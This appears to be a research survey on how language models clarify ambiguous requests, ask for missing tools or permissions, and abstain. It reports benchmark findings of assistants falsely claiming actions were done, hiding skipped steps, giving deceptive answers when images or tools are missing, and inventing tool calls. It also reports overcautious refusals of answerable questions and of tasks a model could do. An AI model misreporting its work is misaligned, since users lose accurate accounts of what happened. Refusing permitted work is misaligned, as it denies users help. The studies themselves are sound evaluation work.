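The researchers tested four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, on three datasets: AmbigQA, a corrected set of 100 questions taken mostly from AmbigQA, and a set of ambiguous requests for database queries. The corrections were needed because some questions labeled ambiguous in AmbigQA are not, such as one about the latest version of the iPhone's software. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the method's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds.

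CircleClar had the best F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. It helped smaller models most. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.5 scored 69 with CircleClar and 68 when it listed the possible answers once. An older method reached 78, though the researchers had tuned its threshold separately for each model and dataset. CircleClar also requires many model calls. A question with three candidate answers takes 6 lists, 3 clarifications and 30 further answers, plus the calls that compare them.

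When the task was to choose among answering, clarifying and abstaining, CircleClar performed best in most settings. Stating its rule in the prompt, without the procedure, worked little better than a general instruction to clarify when necessary. This comparison favors CircleClar because the researchers derived the correct responses from the same rule and a similar test of repeated answers. Among methods that estimate a set of answers, the ranking was mixed when only the choice of response was scored. When the answers in the set also had to be correct, CircleClar did better, mainly on the corrected questions. Comparing repeated answers cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently.

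### Letting a model read its own answers

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach called belief-augmented generation. The model answers a question ten times and then receives all ten replies in a new prompt, with instructions to answer if the replies largely agree, ask for clarification if they address different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. The method needs no training and works with any model.

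One example is the question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" Merry Clayton sang on the recording, and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. If the model's ten replies mention both women and say where each one sang, it can ask a good clarifying question. If the replies contain six unrelated names, they are probably guesses.

The researchers tested the method on 1,832 AmbigQA questions with six models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model asked for clarification, another model played a user who had one reading of the question in mind and replied "I don't know" to off-topic questions. With the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 12.4 points over ordinary answering, and by 18.5 points when the model could repeat the procedure before its final reply and abstain at that stage too.

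These figures exclude every question on which the model abstained, so a model can raise its accuracy by skipping questions it would have got wrong. Skipping them is partly the aim, since models answering in the ordinary way asked a clarifying question or abstained only 3% of the time. But it also means that the gains don't mainly reflect good clarifying questions. Most of the improvement for the two Qwen models came from abstaining, while Gemini's came more evenly from all three responses.

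The models had trouble deciding whether to clarify or abstain. A model's ten replies to a question can differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model is making things up, and the two cases can look alike. When its replies named several actors for one role, a model sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the differences and asked which adaptation the user meant. Averaged over the three prompts, 55% to 64% of the questions a model chose to clarify were ambiguous, depending on the model, compared with 52% to 55% of those it answered directly. The models were therefore only slightly better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions.

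A reply from the user did not always help either. After clarification, the entropy of Gemini's answers to the same question, a measure of how widely they spread, fell by 54%. The drop for OLMo3-7B was under 2%. Baan and colleagues suspect that some models lack the facts they need to use a clarification, even when the clarifying question is good.

*What Is a Clarification?* compared CircleClar with other methods, including belief-augmented generation. It found that in most settings, belief-augmented generation chose among the three responses about as well as a system that always gives the same one. Such a system scores one third on balanced accuracy, the measure used, which averages the success rates on questions that call for each response.

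The two results are compatible. Baan and colleagues scored final answers and did not penalize abstentions, while the later test scored the choice of response, used mostly newer models, and took its correct labels from CircleClar's own rule. A method can prevent many wrong answers and still ask for clarification when the question has only one reading, or abstain when a one-word clarification would have settled the question.

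### Finding the missing detail

A model that notices missing information still has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this step separately, using problems that lack exactly one value. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. As an equation, this is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1, so the model should ask for *x*₀, the number of eggs she had at the start. The model chooses its question from a list, which makes grading exact.

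As of March 2025, the best models picked correctly on more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but the best results were only 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems, which require finding the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks. The logic puzzles had an average of 38 variables, compared with 3.5 in the mathematics problems. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep still solved 99.8% of the logic puzzles, so their size alone does not make them hard for a computer.

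Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee that a model could choose the right clarifying question. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve a completed version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, but it chose the right question for only 37% of them. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, because each answer is either true or false, but luck can't account for the whole difference.

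#### When several details are missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, from researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind, extends this approach to problems that lack several values. Suppose a hidden animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers, are enough to identify any of the four, but no two questions from the available list are always enough. The problem therefore has *k* = 3, where *k* is the smallest number of values guaranteed to settle the answer. A particular animal may need fewer, since a "yes" to gills already identifies the shark.

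The MT-InfoSeek framework contains 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Its main measure, final sufficiency, is whether the information a model collected determines the answer, regardless of the answer the model gives. Final accuracy can be misleading, since a mid-sized model in an earlier medical test answered 60–70% of cases correctly before asking any questions.

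The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one. But they misjudged how many values were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. When asked to name the missing values, no model identified the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing values or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many values were missing improved these results only modestly.

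They also tended to stop asking too soon. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found the same habit in assistants preparing to draw a picture for a user. Even after being trained to ask questions, assistants that could choose when to stop usually asked fewer questions than others were required to ask.

A poor first question usually did little damage. On logic problems with at least two gaps, 12 of 14 models ended with enough information about as often when only their second question was useful as when their first was; the rates differed by no more than five percentage points. Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns, so that each answer could guide the next question, also often helped.

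In medicine, the order of the questions also mattered. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they gathered all the necessary facts. In a sample dialogue from the project, a patient has arm pain. The model asks where the pain is worst, and the patient says the hand. It is worth asking whether the fingers change color in the cold and whether a finger catches when it bends only after that answer. These questions lead to a diagnosis of trigger finger.

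MT-InfoSeek treats every question as an equally small burden, and its sources always know the answer or say that the question doesn't apply cleanly. Real users may be busy, mistaken or inconsistent. An agent with several blockers to clear, like those in the tasks by Trinh and colleagues, would have to weigh the benefit of asking one question at a time against the annoyance of repeated interruptions.

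### Questions that matter and that users can answer

People seeking legal advice often can't tell which facts matter. *InsufficiencyBench* contains 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions missing facts on which the outcome depends, with annotations by practicing attorneys. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continued training of large models, describes a similar test. In one item, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the user hasn't said which state's law applies or who owns the goat.

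Both tests use the *F*₂ score, 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), where recall (*R*) is the share of missing facts that the model identifies and precision (*P*) is the share of the facts it flags that really are missing. The score gives recall more weight, on the view that a lawyer who overlooks a fact does more harm than one who asks too much. A model that asked only about the goat's owner would score 0.56, while one that asked about the owner, the state and two irrelevant matters would score 0.83.

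InsufficiencyBench tested ten frontier models. None scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. Some models hedged on everything, while others made up the missing facts without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly.

Instructing a model to ask for clarification does not ensure that it asks a useful question. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, requires the model to ask for clarification and gives it two rounds to do so. The model passes if it asks at least one relevant question that the facts of the case can answer. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, failed in about 26% of consultations.

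#### Evidence from software repair

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) also studied relevance and answerability in *Asking What Matters*, using reports of software bugs. When they removed different kinds of information from real reports and let a coding agent attempt the repairs, its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated that error messages and similar details of the failure contributed most to success, nearly twice as much as guidance on how to write the fix, but the ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

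How often a detail is missing does not reliably indicate its value. Software versions and settings were missing from only 3% of the underspecified reports the researchers examined, but their estimated contribution was comparatively high.

In the study, a question counted as answerable if the full report contained the information it asked for. Users could usually supply what they had in front of them, such as an error log or a version number. A user can say which Python version they are running, but working out the optimal version is the agent's job. As the agent asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable and its success leveled off. The full report is an imperfect substitute for a real user, who may know more than they wrote down or may have forgotten some of it.

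Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train a small model that writes questions for the coding agent. On 250 reports with missing details, the agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without clarification and 41.6% when given the full report. It succeeded 36.8% of the time with the small model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three repairs. However, the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. About 26% of the small model's questions were about details of the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

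Bad questions wasted the user's time and seemed to hinder the agent. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the agent's success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. They attribute this to useless exchanges that cluttered the agent's context. For one bug report, a smaller version of GPT-5 asked only for information already in the report, and GPT-5 asked only for information the user could not provide. The trained model asked nothing and let the agent begin.

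## Requesting support when a tool, file or permission is missing

Before an assistant can ask for access to a mail account, it has to detect that it lacks access. This can be difficult because a model can only determine which tools it has from the text in its context.

The tool list in the system prompt shows which tools are available and what parameters each accepts. Attached files appear in the context too, so if a user mentions "the attached report" and there isn't one, they probably forgot to attach it or the upload failed. The assistant can discover other gaps only when it tries something and gets an error message or an empty result.

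Ross and colleagues point out that a model trained to use a weather tool may try to call it in a customer-service application that doesn't have one.

### Finding the gap

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated car with 58 tools for navigation, windows, email and so on. Some tasks remove a tool, one parameter of a tool, or part of the information a tool returns. When a driver asks for the fastest route to Paris, for example, the assistant might have no tool for finding routes, a tool that no longer accepts a destination, or a tool that returns "unknown" instead of a list of routes. An assistant that read only the names of its tools would notice the missing tool but not the missing parameter or the missing routes.

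Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe one of these tasks in detail. The car's windows are fogging up, and the driver asks the assistant to close them and turn on the front defrost. The assistant can work out what is missing in three steps:

1. List what the task requires. The car's rules allow front defrost only with the fan at level 2, air directed at the windshield, and the air conditioning on.
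2. Compare this with what is available. The assistant can control the windows, the defrost and the air conditioning, but it has no tool for the fan, which is off.
3. Find the one addition that would close the gap, which here is control of the fan.

An assistant built on GPT-5.5 didn't raise the fan speed but told the driver that the defrost was on. With written guidance from Wu and colleagues, the same model closed the windows and explained that it couldn't turn on the defrost because it had no way to raise the fan speed. This reply is much better because the driver learns what is missing and why it matters. The assistant could also have asked the driver to turn up the fan by hand, which would probably have solved the problem in seconds.

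An assistant can also wrongly conclude that it lacks a tool, file or permission. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) presents a program that reviews an in-car assistant's replies before the driver hears them. If a draft says that the assistant cannot check the rear window, the program checks whether the assistant has already tried to read the window positions. If it has not, the assistant must try before it can give that reply.

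### What to put in the request

An assistant makes a useful request by naming the missing item, explaining why the task needs it, asking for the narrowest access that would be enough, and stating how it will use that access. For the expenses email, the assistant might write: "To send Anna the June travel total, I need permission to send one message from your work account. I don't need to read your inbox. Here is the draft."

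When the assistant asks for a specific permission and explains why it needs it, the user knows exactly what to do and may see an easier way to do it. For example, a user who sees that the assistant only needs to send one short message may prefer to copy the draft and send it themselves. Narrow access also limits the damage if the assistant makes a mistake, whereas an assistant with full control of a mailbox could delete or forward unrelated messages.

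The request also has to reach someone who can grant it. For example, an employee often can't connect a new application to the company's mail system. The assistant should then say that an administrator has to do it, and write a request for the employee to pass on.

A bare "I can't send email" leaves the user to guess whether the obstacle is permanent. But an assistant can also ask for too much. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 for deceptive behavior, it included a test for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it had already found in GPT-5.1.

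### Inventing what is missing

A model may make up what it lacks instead of asking for it. It can call a tool that isn't on its list, fill a required field with an invented value, or reply as if a tool had returned a result.

*Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (Yang, Park et al., 2024) tested whether models can tell when they lack the tools or information to fulfill a request. The researchers started with requests that a model could fulfill with the tools provided. They then either swapped the right tool for a similar but unsuitable one or deleted necessary details from the request, producing 1,610 altered requests. Models saw both the original and altered versions and had to say whether the tools could fulfill the request. On requests based on real web services, GPT-4 was right 72% of the time when tools were swapped and 57% of the time when details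 were deleted. Six of the ten models scored between 49% and 53% with deleted details, about what they would get by guessing, because they said yes to almost everything. *AgentAbstain* later found that agents also notice missing tools more easily than missing information.

Ross and colleagues designed When2Call to test what a model would do next, which a yes-or-no test doesn't show. They started with human-written requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), an existing test of tool use. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, removed the requests that a knowledgeable model could answer without a tool. It then wrote up to two new versions of each remaining request, one without a detail that the tool requires and one that asks for something related that the tool can't do. Of the 3,652 questions in the finished test, there are 1,295 where a model should call a tool, 1,062 where it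 should ask a follow-up question, and 1,295 where it should say that it can't answer.

Each question comes with four prewritten replies: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the assistant can't answer. The reply the model is most likely to produce, after adjusting for length, counts as its choice. These likelihoods can't be calculated for closed models such as GPT-4o, so those models wrote their own replies to a sample of 300 questions, and a judge model sorted the replies into the four types.

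Some of the questions come with no tools, so a model that chooses the tool call must have invented the tool. Ross and colleagues define the tool hallucination rate as the share of these questions on which a model chooses the tool call. The rate was 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, 57% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, 23% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and 9% for xLAM 8x22B, a model specialized for tool use. It was 26% for GPT-4o and 22% for GPT-4 Turbo, but the closed models were tested on only 18 questions without tools.

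Models also differed in how they went wrong. On the 1,295 questions where the correct response was "unable to answer", Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call 1,030 times and "unable to answer" only 50 times. Qwen 2.5 72B chose a tool call 478 times, a follow-up question 599 times and "unable to answer" only 56 times. A follow-up question wastes the user's time here, because the assistant still won't have the right tool after the user replies.

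A perfect score on these When2Call questions wouldn't show that a model can request support, because the benchmark has no separate option for that. To create the "unable to answer" replies, the researchers told Mixtral to explain in at most 40 words that the assistant couldn't perform the task. Some replies also contained a follow-up question, which the researchers listed as a flaw in the data. Treating this as a flaw makes sense for their test, because the four options have to be distinct.

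### What training changed

Ross and colleagues also trained two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to make these choices. They compared three versions of each. The baseline learned from existing examples of tool use. The second version also learned from correct When2Call replies. The third started from the baseline and received preference training on pairs of correct and wrong replies. In half of these pairs, both replies were tool calls, and the wrong one had missing or incorrect details or left out a call. The researchers added these pairs to keep the model from getting worse at ordinary tool use.

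The table shows the results for the larger model. The first three rows give the share of questions on which it chose the right type of reply.

| Measure | Baseline | Fine-tuning on When2Call | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should call a tool | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Should ask a follow-up question | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Should say it can't answer | 17% | 40% | 66% |
| Tool hallucination rate | 19% | 7% | 1.2% |
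| Correct tool calls on BFCL | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

Both kinds of training greatly reduced how often the model invented tools, but they also made it less likely to choose a tool call when it had the right tool and all the necessary details. After preference training, it chose "unable to answer" on 138 of these 1,295 questions, compared with 7 for the baseline. In an application, it would sometimes tell users that it couldn't do a task when it could.

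The size of this loss is uncertain. On BFCL, where the model writes its own tool calls, the version with preference training did as well as the baseline. Ross and colleagues emphasize this result and recommend preference training over fine-tuning. They also found that the multiple-choice method can underrate trained models, which learn particular ways of wording a reply. But the smaller model's BFCL score dropped from 57.9% to 51.7% with fine-tuning and to 54.0% with preference training, so some of the loss is probably real.

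The quality of the questions also matters. In a sample of 50 questions labeled "unable to answer," the researchers found 9 that were flawed, for example because they were vaguely worded or because a model could partly answer them without a tool. They found no flaws in 50 questions that called for a follow-up.

### What a person can supply

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do better when they can ask a person for help. Its benchmark, Fail-TaLMs, has 1,749 requests and 906 working web tools. The researchers deleted key details from some requests and withheld necessary tools for others. Some of the withheld tools did things a person could easily do instead, such as telling a joke, while others did complex work, such as simulating a rocket launch. The models could contact the person at any time, the same way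 they called a tool.

When details were missing, human help raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 31% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 61%. When a complex tool was missing, success rates fell slightly with help, from 9% to 7% for Claude and from 11% to 10% for GPT-4o. A person can easily supply a missing detail, such as the city for a weather request, but can't do the work of a complex tool such as a rocket simulator.

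Help made little difference when a person could replace the missing tool. Claude improved from 41% to 43% and GPT-4o from 44% to 45%. One likely reason is that the models seldom asked for help. Claude contacted the person on 19% of these requests and GPT-4o on 15%. When asked directly whether it had the right tools, Claude recognized 85% of the time that a complex tool was missing, but it contacted the person on only 27% of such requests.

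Requesting support may still be useful despite these results, which come from 2024 models. The person in the experiment could answer questions but could not give the model the missing tool. A real user can often connect an account, upload a file or grant a permission so that the assistant can do the work itself. Fail-TaLMs shows that a person is a poor substitute for a complex tool, but it doesn't measure how often models would succeed if users granted what the models asked for.

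### Hiding a step that could not be done

In a longer task, the missing tool may be needed for only one step, which an assistant can easily skip without telling the user. In an example from Kirmayr and colleagues, a driver asks for the sunroof to be half open. The car's rules require the sunshade to be fully open first, but the researchers have removed the tool that moves it. The assistant opens the sunroof anyway and tells the driver that the sunshade is fully open, although it never moved.

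Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks that models often failed. Among those with something removed, GPT-4.1 falsely reported an action as done in about 40% of its failures. GPT-5 did this less often, but in about 70% of its failures it didn't mention a secondary step it couldn't carry out, such as a required weather check. A driver is unlikely to notice this omission because the main request appears to have succeeded.

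To pass one of these tasks, the assistant has to acknowledge the limitation but doesn't have to ask for anything. A language model plays the driver, is told what the researchers removed, and judges the reply. When the researchers checked five attempts at each of 90 tasks, they found 8 tasks that GPT-5 failed only because the simulated driver made mistakes.

Each model normally attempts each task three times. The table covers only tasks with something removed, and shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded. The public and hidden tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

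| Model | Tasks | Single attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Public | 39% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Public | 45% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | Public | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | Not reported | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b with Matveev's program | Public test portion | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the program by Bouchekir and colleagues | Hidden, 10 tasks | 90% | 70% |

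The last three rows come from entries to a CAR-bench competition, published in August and September 2026. In *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026), the model writes a short program to carry out each request, and ordinary code checks which tools exist in that task. If a tool returns "unknown," the code marks the value as missing. The program stops as soon as it tries to use that value, and the assistant has to say what is missing. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b passed only 37% of these tasks on its own. With these checks, it did far better than GPT-5.5 did without them.

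Bouchekir and colleagues also rely on ordinary code. If a draft reply says "I have closed all windows" but the assistant never called the window tool, their program sends the draft back. Their assistant did better on tasks with something removed than on ambiguous requests, only 40% of which it handled successfully in all three attempts. They say this is because code can check whether a tool exists or an action took place, but not whether the assistant should have asked the driver a question.

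The high scores on public tasks probably overstate how well these methods would work elsewhere. Matveev's system succeeded in all three attempts on 60% of 30 hidden tasks of all types, compared with 87% of the public test tasks. Wu and colleagues used a second model to study successful and failed attempts and write short guides for the assistant. These guides raised GPT-5.5 from 60% to 94.5% on public tasks, but they were based on attempts at those same tasks. Similar guides raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 50% to 70% on the hidden tasks, which is still a large gain, though it comes from only 30 tasks.

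### Missing images and broken browsers

Developers run similar tests before they release a model and publish the results in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with an older model, o3. When testers asked about charts but left out the images, 87% of o3's replies were deceptive, compared with 9% of GPT-5's. When the web browser didn't work, the rates were 61% and 11%. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not overcome, such as missing network access, they were 47% and 17%.

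OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, with tools switched off, error codes in place of results, or important content deleted from the request. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. This discourages made-up results, but users need more than an admission. If someone forgot to attach a chart, the model should also tell them that they can upload it and get an answer.

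The improvement didn't carry over to every later model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, reports that GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when images were missing:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browser | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
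| Ordinary use, all kinds of deception | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The missing-image figures count attempts to answer, so they may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%. OpenAI found that some prompts required a fixed format, such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 followed this instruction even when the image was missing. Strict formats can't fully explain the increase, because the rate of attempted answers also rose when the requirements were lenient.

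A strict output format can leave an assistant with no permitted way to ask for what it needs. For example, if a developer's program accepts only an integer, the assistant can't ask the user to upload a missing chart. The developer can fix this by allowing one more output, such as a code that means an image is missing, which the program can turn into a request to the user.

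## Abstaining when the needed information cannot be obtained

An assistant should abstain when the evidence it is allowed to use doesn't settle the question and no permitted clarification or access would change that. If a user simply forgot to attach a chart, the assistant shouldn't abstain, because the user can upload it.

Information can be unavailable for four reasons, and the model should tell the user something different in each case. The questions below about the president and the tigers come from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026).

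| Reason | Example | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who will be president of the United States in 2075? | No source has the answer, so there is no point in searching |
| The permitted source doesn't contain it | Q4 revenue, from a table that ends at Q3 | Where the assistant looked, what was absent, and that another source may have it |
| The model doesn't know it | Who won a minor local election in 1950, with no documents or search tool? | The answer probably exists, and where to look for it |
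| The question assumes something false | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Tigers don't lay eggs; they give birth to cubs |

A good abstention also includes whatever the evidence does support, such as revenue through the third quarter.

An assistant can't always tell whether nobody knows an answer or only the model doesn't, but researchers can because they have the correct answers. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to abstain, includes a method that collects 256 answers from a model to the same question and treats the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all of them are wrong. An assistant in a conversation can't run that check, so it should say "I don't know this" unless it has good reason to say that nobody does. If a search tool would probably find the answer and the rules allow one, the assistant should request the tool instead of abstaining.

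Few tests examine what a model says after it declines to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores the explanation as well as the abstention, but only on its own test questions, because older benchmarks lack the necessary annotations. Most of the results below therefore show whether models abstained, not whether the user learned anything from it.

### How often models abstain

AbstentionBench is the broadest of these tests. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. They made three of these by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems so that only the final question remained. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Asking a clarifying question counts as abstaining.

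Researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with key details missing. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. More accurate models were not always better at abstaining, and they tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since their training.

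Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasizes. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. However, the comparison covered only two models, and changing the reasoning effort of o1 had mixed effects.

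*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Across six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. Training that rewarded them for stopping sooner improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

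The same researchers gave 24 of the questions to people and analyzed replies from 83 of them. People recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favors the people because they first saw examples of both kinds and then chose between two buttons, while the models had to write their own replies.

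Larger commercial models also have clear weaknesses. Pan and colleagues tested three of them on six AbstentionBench datasets, one for each of the benchmark's scenarios. The table shows the models' recall.

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Underspecified intent | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Subjective question | 86% | 93% | 100% |
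| Underspecified context | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Stale information | 73% | 36% | 20% |

All three models usually recognized when nobody knows the answer, but they missed about a third or more of the false premises and incomplete mathematics problems. The samples seem small, since the three scores on the subjective questions, for example, match 12, 13 and 14 correct abstentions out of 14. Pan and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to abstain, and its recall was similar in most scenarios, which again suggests that size matters little.

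The low scores for stale information may not be failures. Kirichenko and colleagues label these questions unanswerable if the answer changed after the models' training data ended. A newer model may have learned the new answer. If Pan and colleagues kept the old labels, that model would lose credit for answering correctly. Gemini 3 abstained least on this dataset and had the highest accuracy, which fits that explanation.

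Questions with images are difficult too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much worse than human experts at deciding when to abstain. However, it estimated the experts' performance from other scores instead of testing experts.

### Recognizing a flaw and naming it

AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out. A model can therefore score well without knowing why it should abstain. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, measured the two abilities separately. They started with 100 questions, each with a source passage, that leading models could answer correctly. Language models then edited the question or passage to introduce one of six flaws:

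- an ambiguity;
- a contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million;
- a missing fact;
- a false premise;
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income;
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't support.

Some edits were mild enough that a careful reader could still answer. For each of the 1,600 resulting items, the tested model had to answer or give a code for the flaw. A second version, with 1,506 items, used several documents per question.

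GPT-4o detected flaws well, failing to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it named the flaw correctly only 54.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, which requires the model to give the right code, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

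When models gave the wrong code, they often chose "missing information". That code made up a quarter of all responses on the single-document version, and models frequently used it for ambiguous questions and for sources with the wrong level of detail. For an ambiguous question, this mistake sends the user looking for another document when a one-word clarification would be enough. The mistake is less serious for the question about the city's average income, because a source that lists only two salaries really is missing that information. Some of the low scores may therefore occur because the categories overlap.

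A person who checked samples of Muhamed and colleagues' items accepted 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several. *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in multi-agent systems, raises the broader objection that questions altered by researchers may not resemble those people actually ask. But it also cites an earlier benchmark, ConfuseBench, on which models likewise had trouble identifying the cause of their uncertainty.

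Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning did not help much here either, improving its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Since the extra reasoning did not lower accuracy, the losses on AbstentionBench probably depend on how developers train a reasoning model, not just on how long it reasons.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

A search tool works well when a model lacks a fact that someone has published. If nobody knows the answer, searching can't help and may make the model more likely to give one anyway.

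Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it. But they abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. The study counted clarifying questions as abstentions.

Much of that loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most models, search helped with answerable questions much more than it hurt with unanswerable ones. An assistant should still have search, but it shouldn't assume a question has an answer just because the search returns results.

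Whether the models abstained seems to depend heavily on what their searches returned. They abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when every result appeared to support some answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when every result suggested that the question was unanswerable. Results of this second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the documents that models found for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write about what they know.

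The documents may not have caused this difference, because a question for which a search returns only warnings may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added artificial documents saying that the questions had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search tool may have ranked these documents too low for the models to see them. Models also abstained less when they searched the open web (46.5% of the time) than when they searched Wikipedia (50.2%).

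Earlier questions in a conversation can have a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. A user who has received several good answers in a row may therefore be more likely to get an invented one next.

### Taking away the right answer

A model that abstains often may just be cautious rather than better at recognizing when it should abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that separates caution from this ability. Its dataset, ArcticQA, has 194 questions based on findings from Arctic research. In the test, ArcticAbstain, each question comes with the correct answer, three wrong answers, and the option "I abstain from answering." A second version replaces the correct answer with another wrong one and leaves everything else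 unchanged.

If a model abstains when the correct answer is present, Wilcox and colleagues call it false abstention. If it picks an answer when all of them are wrong, they call it false commitment. Eight models answered both versions of every question three times, with these results:

| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
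| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 points. After a correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant for just two, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention rates depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. When no correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked a wrong one about 98% of the time.

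ChatGPT Astra's caution was selective, although it looks overcautious. The totals reported by Wilcox and colleagues imply that when the correct answer was present and the model answered, Astra was right about nine times out of ten, compared with slightly under six out of ten for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

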